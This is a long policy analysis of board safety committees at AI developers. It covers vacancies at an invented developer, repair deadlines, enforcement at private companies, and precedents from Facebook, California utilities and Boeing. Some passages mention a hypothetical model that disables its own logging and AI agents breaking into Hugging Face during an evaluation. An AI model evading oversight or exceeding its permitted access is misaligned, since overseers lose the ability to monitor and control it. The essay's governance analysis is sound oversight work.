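A stand-in director works much better after a sudden resignation. The board would choose her before anyone left, check her independence and send her the committee's papers, so she could take the seat the same day. But she must already be a director, and a small board may have nobody suitable. Holm has four directors outside the committee. If they were two managers and two investors, it would have to elect another director just to have a stand-in. She would also need to understand AI models if the member she replaced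 was the only expert.

Nasdaq has an exception that might help with the shortage of experts. In "exceptional and limited circumstances", a board may put one director who fails Nasdaq's independence test on the audit committee for up to two years, according to Weil. That director must still pass the SEC's stricter test on fees, and may not be a current employee or chair the committee. The company must also publish its reasons. Two years is too long for a safety committee, but a similar exception could let a researcher who left the developer last year fill in for 90 days, provided she no longer owned its shares.

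A company that wanted to delay might appoint a friendly stand-in and never replace her. So her term needs a limit, and the committee's other members should have to approve her.

Review by all the independent directors needs no preparation and brings more people into the decision. But those directors may know little about AI, and under a loose test of independence they may include investors' representatives. This option is the worst at preventing deliberate delay, because a company could leave the seat empty to move the decision from a committee that asks awkward questions to a larger group that may be keener on the release. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require the remaining committee members to agree, and the larger group would then add little.

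Of these rules, only a ban on major releases until the committee is repaired hurts the company if it delays. The ban is hard on a company that has done nothing wrong. Holm would miss its release date because one person changed jobs, and a competitor might release first. The delay would still be right in Holm's case, because no remaining committee member can judge whether the engineers have fixed the logging problem, but in other cases waiting would have no such benefit.

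The ban should exempt security fixes, since holding them back would make customers less safe. "Major release" should cover every model that would normally go to the committee, or the company could avoid the ban by calling its next model an update. A ban on releases alone would not cover training or internal testing, even though testing can cause harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The company should therefore also need a full committee before it starts a dangerous test or gives a new model wider access to the company's systems.

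The best rule combines the release ban with the stand-in. Major releases stop when a seat becomes empty and can resume once a qualified stand-in has joined and read the evidence. The company then has 90 days to appoint a permanent member, or releases stop again. A company that removed the member itself cannot use a stand-in. Under this rule, Holm could still meet its release date if it had prepared a stand-in who understood models. If it was stalling, it would have until 13 May, and each week of delay after that would cost it money.

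A member who loses her independence should stop voting at once, even if it wasn't her fault. The audit committee model is too lenient on this point. The NYSE is a little stricter about pay committees, where such a member may stay only while a majority of the committee is still independent. But a committee of three with one conflicted member still meets that test, and if the other two disagree about a release, her vote decides it. Once she stops voting, she could still stay in the room to answer questions while the stand-in votes.

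### Deadlines for repairing a safety problem

Filling the seat would not fix the logging problem in Holm's model. Under the Accord, companies should make sure that problems are "promptly identified and resolved", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord doesn't define "promptly" in days or name anyone to set the deadline.

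The committee should set the deadline for a repair, after hearing from the engineers and the evaluator who found the problem. Managers have a release date to meet, so they should not set it. For an unreleased model, it is usually best to set no date and instead bar Holm from releasing the model until the repair has passed its tests. The engineers then have no reason to rush out a bad patch.

A model that customers are already using also needs a repair deadline, because people are exposed to the problem until the company fixes it. The committee can reduce the danger in the meantime by ordering temporary limits. If Holm's model were already released, the company could move the logs to a system that the model can't reach, or turn off the features that let it act without supervision. The company might have a day to put these limits in place and a month to finish the full repair. If the month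 passed without a repair, the limits should stay until the committee voted to lift them.

The engineers who made the repair shouldn't confirm that it worked. The Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard points out, so each company has to agree with its evaluator on what counts as a successful repair. They should do this before the engineers start, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to accept whatever result they get.

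The number of tests matters a lot when a problem is rare. Suppose Holm's model switched off its logging in 4 of 1,000 runs, or 0.4%. If the engineers changed nothing, 100 new runs would still have a 67% chance of showing no failures. It would take about 750 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Even this assumes that 0.4% is the true rate, that the runs are independent and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The evaluator should therefore add new tests that the engineers haven't seen.

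Managers may also refuse to make a repair, perhaps because they think the evaluator is wrong or the problem is too small to matter. Audit committees have a procedure for such disputes that would also work well for safety committees. Rule 10A-3 makes the audit committee responsible for resolving disagreements between managers and the outside auditor about financial reporting. The NYSE also requires the committee to meet the auditor separately from managers and to review any limits managers placed on the auditor's work. The exchange suggests that the committee also review corrections the auditor proposed but dropped as immaterial. A safety committee could ask its evaluators for a similar list of findings that managers had persuaded them to drop.

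Resolving a disagreement helps only if managers have to accept the result. The committee can withhold its approval of an unreleased model. It also needs the power to order the company to restrict or withdraw a released model, and the board should grant that power in advance. If managers still refuse, the committee should take the matter to the full board, which can dismiss the chief executive. The limits on the model should stay in force until the board has met, because otherwise managers would gain time by refusing.

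An empty seat makes this harder, because a short-handed committee may be tempted to extend the engineers' deadline just to avoid an argument it feels unqualified to have. Holm's two remaining members should be able to shorten a safety deadline on their own, but should have to wait for a third member before extending one.

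## Who can enforce the rules when the developer is privately owned?

Holm AI, the invented developer with an empty seat on its safety committee, is privately owned, so no stock exchange can punish it for releasing its model before filling the seat. Investors, shareholders, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can hold a private developer to its contracts, charter and public statements, and shareholders can sue directors who ignored a serious danger. But unless a charity controls the developer, none of them can easily make it set up a safety committee it never promised. That would take a new law, preferably one that applies to developers above a certain size, whoever owns them.

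### Which developers are still private?

OpenAI is the only signatory of the White House Accord that is neither publicly traded nor a subsidiary of a publicly traded company. It filed for a listing in June 2026 and hoped to complete it that year, but now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. OpenAI is also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

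OpenAI's listing could be delayed again. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready in 2027, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that the company also wants cash in reserve in case of a delay. CNA reported that the signatories aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January. OpenAI will almost certainly still be private then.

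Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. That price values the company at about $1.1 trillion, counting only existing shares, according to The Tech Portal. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have been public for many years.

The problem of private ownership probably won't disappear within months, because new developers start out private and can stay that way for a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic trained frontier models for years before either filed for a listing.

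### What a private company escapes

A private company has no stock exchange to set a minimum size for its committees or threaten to delist it. Most of the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also don't apply to it, so it doesn't have to file a report when a director resigns.

Even a very large company can avoid these rules. Federal law requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to start reporting to the SEC once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. But employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and an investment fund normally counts as one holder no matter how many people have invested in it.

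Even a private company may not lie to the people who buy its shares. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million with false claims about its technology. OpenAI could face a similar case if it misled investors in its current funding round about its safety committee. But the fraud rules don't require OpenAI to have such a committee, and they protect investors rather than the public.

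Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. The corporation does not have to publish the report or mention its committees in it.

### Investors and lenders

Investors in a private company can write their own rules into the investment contract. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually receive preferred shares, which often carry a veto over important decisions. In one Delaware case they cite, a single firm came to own more than 65% of a start-up.

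The fund that owns 8% of Holm could have asked for a clause that forbids any major release while the safety committee has fewer than three members. Since 2024, Delaware's company statute has expressly allowed companies to accept such limits in contracts with their shareholders. If Holm planned to go ahead with the 1 March release anyway, the fund could ask a court to stop it. But the fund would make money from the release, so it has little reason to insist on the clause or go to court over it. It could also waive the clause without telling anyone outside the company.

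OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 suggests how investors may behave when a board challenges a chief executive. Fan and Nguyen recount that a day after the board dismissed Sam Altman, reports emerged that it wanted him back because of pressure from investors and employees. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, a major investor, which had assured them of jobs. Altman returned within five days. The investors were clearly not trying to strengthen the board's position, but this isn't clean evidence about disputes over safety, because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and never properly explained the accusation.

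Investors have the most influence when a company is short of money. Fan and Nguyen note that new investors in a bad funding round may insist on a new board. OpenAI's present difficulties therefore give its investors an unusually good chance to ask for safety terms. But the doubts Exame reports are about money. OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

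Lenders may be better placed than shareholders to insist on a safety committee. OpenAI plans to borrow in the debt markets, according to Exame, and a loan contract can let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower breaks a condition. A lender is owed the same amount whether a model is a modest success or a huge one, so it has less to gain than a shareholder from a risky release. But it has no reason to care about harm to outsiders if the borrower can still pay.

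### The duty to monitor

A shareholder can bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, against directors who failed to oversee the business. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore the information it provides. Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

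The directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream led to *Marchand v. Barnhill*, faced the first kind of claim. Although the company made little besides ice cream, the complaint alleged that its board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes did not show that the directors had heard about them. The case later settled for $60 million. Because Blue Bell was private, the duty would apply at Holm too.

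The Boeing case followed two crashes of the company's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim that the board had neglected aeroplane safety. Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on financial risk, and no committee was directly responsible for aeroplane safety. In the settlement, insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The company agreed to have at least three directors with experience in fields such as aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

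These cases suggest that an AI developer should have a board committee for model safety, and that adding the subject to an audit committee's agenda instead could be risky. They are much less useful for judging how good the committee has to be. SolarWinds, a software company, had made two board committees responsible for cybersecurity before hackers used its product to break into thousands of its customers' systems. The plaintiffs alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's listing and the discovery of the attack. The court thought this was poor oversight, but it dismissed the suit in 2022 because it found no bad faith.

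The SolarWinds directors also benefited because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke a law. Delaware's courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging a business risk. Blue Bell had to follow food safety rules and Boeing had to satisfy aviation regulators. Another suit that survived alleged that the directors of the drug company Clovis Oncology ignored signs that managers were breaking the rules of a clinical trial. In most places, no legally binding protocol governs a developer's own tests. California's SB 53 partly changes this, because a large developer that breaks its published safety framework also breaks the law, and directors who knew about the breach would be in a weaker position.

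At Holm, the two remaining committee members have heard about the logging problem, so the first kind of claim would probably fail. A shareholder would have to show that the members knew the release was dangerous or unlawful and approved it in bad faith. The vacancy might help show that they were poorly informed, but wouldn't be enough by itself. Such a suit also usually comes after the damage, and any money goes to the company, not to the people its model has hurt.

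### Inspecting the records

Shareholders who suspect a problem can ask to see the company's records before they sue. In Delaware, a holder of even one share has this right if she has a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and some credible evidence for her suspicion. Amendments in March 2025 normally limit her to a list of formal documents, but the list is useful here because it includes board committee minutes, the papers directors received for their decisions, and questionnaires in which directors describe ties that could affect their independence.

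A Holm shareholder could use this right to learn whether the committee discussed the logging problem, and what the fund partner disclosed about herself after joining the board. The shareholder probably couldn't find out before 1 March, because the company has five business days to respond and a court case over a refusal can take months. Holm could also require her to keep the documents confidential. Some start-ups ask employees to give up their inspection rights when they receive share options, which removes the right from many of the shareholders who know the company best.

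### The 2% threshold

Public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic must balance profit against other interests, and section 367 of Delaware's company law limits who can sue over that duty. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the dollar threshold applies once the company is worth more than $100 million.

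The table shows the difference, assuming for comparison that Holm is also a public benefit corporation. The figures for private companies are rough because the law counts shares, and a start-up's classes of shares may differ in value.

| Company and valuation | Stake needed while private | Stake needed once listed |
|---|---|---|
| Holm, $2 billion | $40 million | $2 million |
| Anthropic, $1.1 trillion at its offer price | $22 billion | $2 million, about 24,100 shares |
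| OpenAI, $1.25 trillion sought in December 2026 | $25 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, $1.4 trillion sought in September 2026 | $28 billion | $2 million |

Only a handful of OpenAI's shareholders can have a stake worth $28 billion. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, though new investment has probably reduced both stakes. The Foundation has little need to sue because it can replace the directors. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and would lose money from a delay. Once OpenAI lists, a small pension fund could bring the case.

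Even then, the suit would be a weak way to enforce rules on a safety committee. Directors meet their legal duty to balance interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgement could approve it. A shareholder could challenge a release that directors approved without reading the test results, or one in which they had a personal stake, but could not use the duty to demand a third committee member or a stricter independence test. Directors with no conflict of interest would probably not have to pay damages, so the best result would be a court order. People harmed by a model can't bring this suit unless they own enough shares.

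A rule in the company's charter would be much easier to enforce. Shareholders can generally ask a court to hold a company to its charter, and the 2% threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty. If Holm's charter said that no model may be released without two votes from a committee with three serving members, a shareholder with only a few shares could ask a court to stop the release on 1 March. But the company would first have to adopt such a rule, and the board and shareholders could later amend it.

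### Attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities because few others can. A charity has no shareholders, and courts seldom let ordinary members of the public sue over how it is run. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used this supervisory power to get OpenAI to accept their terms for its safety committee.

An attorney general's power over a charity can extend to a business that the charity controls. In 2002 the trust that controlled Hershey, the chocolate company, planned to sell it, and Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to block the sale. The case also shows the risk of political motives, since he was running for governor and the sale was unpopular in Hershey's home town. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had cost the company's shareholders about $2.7 billion.

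The two attorneys general had the most influence over OpenAI while it wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. If the Foundation now left seats on the safety committee empty, they could object and threaten to sue. But their terms set no minimum size for the committee, so they would have to argue that the Foundation was neglecting its charitable mission. That is harder to prove than a breach of a rule requiring three members. If OpenAI went public, it would gain thousands of shareholders, and a court might hesitate to order a drastic remedy that would harm them.

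Most developers are not controlled by a charity. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a public purpose, but its power comes from a special class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic said when it introduced the trust in 2023 that the company and certain groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. Holm has neither a charity nor a trust. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke any company's charter for abusing its powers, but that would be an absurd response to an empty committee seat, and no court is likely to order it.

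### If a company misdescribes its committee

The FTC can act against both listed and privately owned businesses that deceive their customers. It must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Suppose Holm's website promised that "three independent directors approve every model", and Holm released its model after only two had voted. The claim would be false, and a hospital choosing an AI system might well have relied on it. A vaguer promise of "strong board oversight" would be nearly impossible to disprove.

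The Accord has the same problem. A signatory would be at risk if it announced an independent committee that it didn't have, but the White House statement commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting.

The FTC's powers are also limited, because it normally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order, often lasting twenty years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it, as happened with Facebook before the 2019 order that created a privacy committee. State attorneys general have similar consumer protection laws and can often seek penalties without first obtaining an order. California's law allows up to $2,500 for each violation.

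The FTC has authority over companies that operate for their own profit or their members', and OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The FTC could still act against OpenAI Group if the business misdescribed the committee to its customers, but it might struggle to give orders to the Foundation, which appoints the committee's members.

Recent cases suggest that the FTC would act against a plainly false claim about an AI product. DoNotPay, a private company that had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 under an order the FTC finalised in February 2025. That December the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, saying that the order burdened AI innovation. A false claim about a safety committee is closer to DoNotPay's conduct, because the FTC would be correcting an advertisement rather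 than restricting a model.

### Why a listing is only a partial answer

Anthropic's listing gave its shareholders more information and a much lower threshold for some lawsuits. But Nasdaq has no rule on safety committees, so Anthropic could dissolve its committee and remain listed.

Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies weaken other protections. Anthropic uses one to let its president help choose new directors, The Standard reported. Like the NYSE's, the exemptions don't extend to the audit committee. They also don't cover the rule that independent directors must meet regularly without managers. OpenAI would probably qualify too, since the Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors.

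Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't vote for better oversight either, because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes and so also choose the directors that the trust doesn't. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard. Shareholders would then need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the directors, which would make directors harder to remove whether or not they were careful.

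SpaceX's shareholders face much higher barriers because the company is incorporated in Texas. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its offer price, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer To Implement The SEC’s New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026), so a plaintiff would need about $53 billion of shares if the company has adopted the maximum. CNA's *SpaceX would get enhanced protection from Texas laws, filing says* (2026) reports that lawyers and analysts also expected Texas law to let SpaceX restrict many shareholder proposals.

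SpaceX's bylaws add further obstacles. They require most shareholder disputes to go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration in Houston if that court lacks jurisdiction (National Law Review, *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, 2026). They also ban class actions, in which one shareholder sues on behalf of many. The ban matters less for a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf without a class. The SEC cleared the way for the arbitration requirement in September 2025, when it stopped treating mandatory arbitration as a reason to delay a listing.

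These limits may not all last. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers regard the arrangement as untested and expect challenges in court. For now, a shareholder may find it harder to sue the directors of a listed Texas company than those of a private Delaware one. An investor with $10 billion of SpaceX shares might be barred from bringing the kind of duty-to-monitor suit that a Holm investor could try to bring with a single share.

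OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so the Texas limits don't apply to them. Delaware also bars companies from using their charters or bylaws to keep such suits out of Delaware courts. But a company can reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did in Texas after a Delaware court cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package, which Delaware's Supreme Court later restored.

### Rules that reach private companies

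Since 2019, Britain has required large private companies to publish a statement on their corporate governance. The rule applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees, or with more than £200 million in turnover and more than £2 billion in assets. A company need not follow a governance code, but it must explain why if it doesn't. If it does follow one, it must name the code and explain any departures. Many companies use the Wates Principles, a set of six broad principles for private companies that a group chaired by James Wates published in 2018. One covers the composition of the board, but none requires an independent committee.

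A 2022 University of Essex study for the UK's Financial Reporting Council found that the Wates Principles had become the most popular choice of governance code. It also found that the quality of companies' statements varied widely, and that many described their policies without showing what the board had done. A version of the rule for AI developers could require companies to give the names of committee members and the date of each review, which are harder to replace with vague description. The size test would also have to change, because a developer can train a dangerous model with a few hundred employees. Computing power or spending on training would be a better trigger. Even a good reporting rule can only reveal a weak committee to customers and regulators, who then need some way to act on what they learn.

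The government can demand more through its contracts. A US company under foreign ownership that wants classified work may have to set up a "government security committee" on its board. The committee includes managers with security clearances and outside directors whom the government has approved and who have no earlier ties to the company or its owner. If the arrangement breaks down, the company can lose its clearance and the classified work. These rules are close to what a safety committee needs, and they apply to privately owned companies.

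Its record is mixed, though. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure its oversight of these companies was sufficient. Contracts also reach only developers that want government work, and an agency eager to use a new model is a poor judge of whether its developer should wait until a third committee member is appointed.

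A licence would be harder to avoid. In the UK, regulators must approve the chair of a large bank's risk committee before the chair takes the job, even if the bank is privately owned. If the chair leaves unexpectedly, someone can stand in for up to twelve weeks without approval. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the wider system of approvals had improved behaviour, but this is weak evidence because they were answering their own regulator. Approvals have sometimes been slow, and in 2025 the government proposed making the system lighter.

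For AI developers, licensing would need an agency with enough experts to judge candidates and the power to stop a company from operating. It would probably favour established companies, which can more easily wait for a licence. If Congress wanted licences for other reasons, it should make a safety committee one of the conditions, but a committee rule alone doesn't justify creating a licensing system.

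A statute triggered by size is the most practical choice. SB 53 already covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, whether or not they are listed, and the FRONTIER Act would set its own thresholds. A federal law would work better than a state one because courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to questions about a company's board, so a Delaware company could object if California tried to choose its committee members. California could try to avoid this objection by banning the release of a model in the state unless a qualified committee had approved it. Delaware could write the rule into its company law, as Fan and Nguyen propose, but developers that disliked it could move to Texas.

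For decades, Germany has required companies with more than 2,000 employees, including private ones, to give half the seats on their supervisory boards to employees' representatives. Most large companies comply, but some have avoided the rule by using foreign legal forms or by converting to a European company before they reached the threshold. A law on AI developers should therefore count affiliates toward any size threshold and apply to whoever trains the model, whatever their legal form.

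German law also allows a court, on application, to fill a vacant seat on a supervisory board that has been short of members for more than three months, or sooner in an urgent case. A similar rule for Holm would let a regulator or either of the two remaining committee members ask a court to appoint a qualified director after 12 May, or earlier if the company tried to release the model without one.

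## Have compulsory independent committees worked in other industries?

A law requiring AI developers to have safety committees would have precedents. US authorities have required a privacy committee at Facebook and safety committees at California's electric utilities, and a shareholder settlement strengthened Boeing's safety committee. Serious trouble followed in each case, though that doesn't prove the committees made no difference. Studies of larger numbers of companies are a little more encouraging. Companies with independent audit committees tend to publish more reliable accounts, but there is weaker evidence that forcing a company to have one helps. Banks with more independent boards did no better than others in the 2008 financial crisis.

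### Facebook's privacy committee

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order on user privacy. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and create a board committee on privacy under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). The FTC says the court approved the settlement in April 2020.

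Every member of the privacy committee must be an independent director who understands privacy policies and compliance programmes. A nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, decides who qualifies. It must reject employees and anyone whose relationships it thinks would interfere with their judgement. The order sets no fixed test for such relationships, and as the order is worded, the nominating committee also judges the independence of its own members. The order sets no minimum size for the privacy committee and no deadline for filling an empty seat.

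The rules on removal are much stronger. The board can't take a member off the committee unless the nominating committee recommends it. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a member from the board for good-faith work on the committee, even if they give another reason as a pretext. Mark Zuckerberg held more than half of Facebook's votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not remove a member for such work alone.

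The committee also has its own source of information, an outside assessor who tests the privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The assessor meets the committee each quarter, partly without managers in the room. Facebook can't appoint or dismiss the assessor unless a majority of the committee approves. An FTC official must also approve the choice of assessor, and Facebook must send the FTC every report. But the order does not list stopping a product among the committee's duties.

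The FTC majority (2019) predicted that any departures from the order "likely will be detected and remedied quickly". In May 2023 the FTC told the company, by then called Meta, to show why it should not face stricter terms. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya In the Matter of Facebook, Inc*, said the FTC was acting on alleged violations of law and on the assessor's finding that Facebook had not complied with its privacy programme's requirements. According to JD Supra, the FTC thought the programme's weaknesses posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC also alleged that some app developers kept their access to users' private information until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that a user had not opened for 90 days.

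The public evidence doesn't show that the 2020 measures were ineffective, although EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, from a group of campaigners, concluded that they appeared to have been. The FTC blacked out much of its case, and *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors’ Data* (2023), an article critical of the agency, notes that the only visible conduct predates the 2020 order. The developers' access may have continued for a few weeks after the court approved the order, but a committee can hardly be blamed for a practice that began before it existed. The FTC's claims are also allegations, which Meta (2024) answered in a 179-page response.

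The prediction of quick detection has held up better than the prediction of quick repair. Many of the allegations seem to come from the outside assessor's first report, so the assessor found problems fairly early. The FTC acted publicly three years after the court approved the settlement. The committee's terms don't require it to publish anything about its work, so outsiders can't tell whether it spent that time pressing managers to fix the problems or accepting their excuses.

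### California's electric utilities

California rewards utilities for having a safety committee through a yearly safety certificate, which it created in 2019 after wildfires had driven the utility PG&E into bankruptcy. If a certified utility causes a fire, regulators deciding whether it may recover the costs presume that it acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. The certificate may also limit how much the utility must repay the state's wildfire fund, according to the *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* from Energy Safety, the state office that issues the certificates.

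One of the seven conditions in the statute, as published by FindLaw, is a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience". The statute doesn't define that experience, set a minimum number of members or require any of them to be independent. As worded, it would allow a chief executive who had once managed a power station to be the committee's only member.

The disclosure rule is better. Every quarter the utility must report the committee's recommendations and what it did about the previous ones, and the state publishes the reports. This rule would suit AI developers too, because readers could see whether managers follow the committee's advice without learning how each member voted.

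The state can do little if a utility's committee stops functioning between certificates. Energy Safety must issue a certificate to any utility that documents that it meets the seven conditions. The certificate lasts twelve months, or longer if the office is still considering a renewal, and the law provides no way to revoke it. A utility whose committee lost all its members in the second month could keep its legal advantage for the rest of the year.

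When PG&E received its certificate in January 2024, Energy Safety (2024) warned that this did not mean the utility had taken every possible step to prevent fires. PG&E's earlier fires support the warning. The company already had a board committee on nuclear and operational safety in November 2018, when one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. It held a certificate in July 2021, when a tree touched another of its lines and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres.

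Those fires show that a company can have a safety committee and still cause a catastrophe, but not how many fires it would have caused without one. Wind, drought and old equipment strongly affect the number of fires, and PG&E has reported fewer since it began setting its lines to cut the power almost instantly when something touches them. The engineers deserve most of the credit for that. The directors may deserve some if they pushed for the money, but fire statistics can't show whether they do.

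### Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee

Boeing's board created its safety committee in August 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing (2019) named three members: a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines, the head of the power company Duke Energy, and a former head of Continental Airlines. All three had run organisations where mistakes can kill people, but none had made a career of designing aircraft.

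The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) also lists them as defendants in the shareholder suit that accused Boeing's board of neglecting safety. The defendants denied any fault, and their insurers paid the whole settlement, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). It is awkward that a board under suspicion filled its new safety committee from its existing members. A developer setting up a committee after an accident should choose at least some directors who joined the board after the accident.

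No authority had ordered Boeing to create the committee. In January 2021 the Department of Justice (2021) listed it among the remedial steps Boeing had taken after deceiving aviation regulators. The settlement of the shareholder suit later that year required Boeing's chief safety officer and chief compliance officer to report to the committee, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the suit. The Delaware court kept the power to resolve disputes over how the settlement was carried out.

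Boeing's board writes the charter for its safety committee. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) required at least three independent directors, who should have relevant expertise "to the extent possible", and that rule was in force when the next accident happened. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) has the same rule. It also requires at least two votes for any decision, but the committee can avoid this by delegating its authority to a subcommittee of one. The board can remove members whenever it likes. The committee reviews safety and makes recommendations, but the charter gives it no power to halt production.

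On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair rivets but had not made the required record. Without the record, nobody inspected the panel after it was closed, and four bolts were missing, according to *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents.

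The NTSB found that Boeing had "repetitive and systemic" trouble with its process for removing parts, and that the company's safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the accident. That system is the first item on the list of matters the committee now reviews. Part-time directors could not have noticed four missing bolts, but a board committee should find a weakness that lasts for years. On this evidence, Boeing's committee either missed the weakness or failed to get it fixed.

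The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and weak enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration. *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists nineteen new recommendations, none of them about Boeing's board. In one, the NTSB asks for an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, a job that a strong board committee might already have done.

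| Case | Who may serve | Minimum size | Who can enforce the rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Independent directors with privacy and compliance experience, as judged by a nominating committee | None | The FTC, the Justice Department and a federal court | The FTC alleged breaches in 2023; Meta contested them |
| California utilities | Members with relevant safety experience | None | A state office, by withholding the yearly certificate | PG&E held a certificate when the Dixie Fire started |
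| Boeing | Independent directors, with expertise "to the extent possible" | Three | The board itself; a Delaware court for the settlement's terms | The door-panel accident of January 2024 |

### Audit committees and accounting errors

Researchers can compare audit committees across hundreds of companies, and accounting errors leave a record. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2002) used 692 yearly observations of large US companies from the early 1990s to study "abnormal accruals", the part of the gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow that a statistical model can't explain. A large figure may mean managers manipulated the accounts.

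Klein found that companies whose audit committees were more independent had smaller abnormal accruals. The difference was greatest between committees with a majority of outside directors and those without one. She found no meaningful further benefit when every member was independent, which Congress required the year her study came out.

Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, used a more visible sign of failure, the correction of published annual results. They paired each of 88 companies that had to make such corrections between 1991 and 1999 with a company of similar size in the same industry, on the same exchange and with a similar type of auditor. The companies that had to correct their results were less likely to have an audit committee that was fully independent, met at least four times a year, or included a member with financial expertise.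 A second comparison, of 44 companies accused of fraud and 44 others, gave similar results.

These findings are respectable, but the companies had chosen their own committees. An honest chief executive may be both more willing to accept independent directors and less likely to falsify the accounts. Her honesty, rather than the committee, would then explain the accurate accounts. Abbott and colleagues could match companies by size and industry but not by the honesty of their managers.

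The bias can also run the other way, and probably does for safety committees. Boeing created its committee after two crashes, and Facebook's followed a $5 billion penalty. A researcher who compared companies with and without such committees might find more disasters at those that had them, because the disasters led to the committees.

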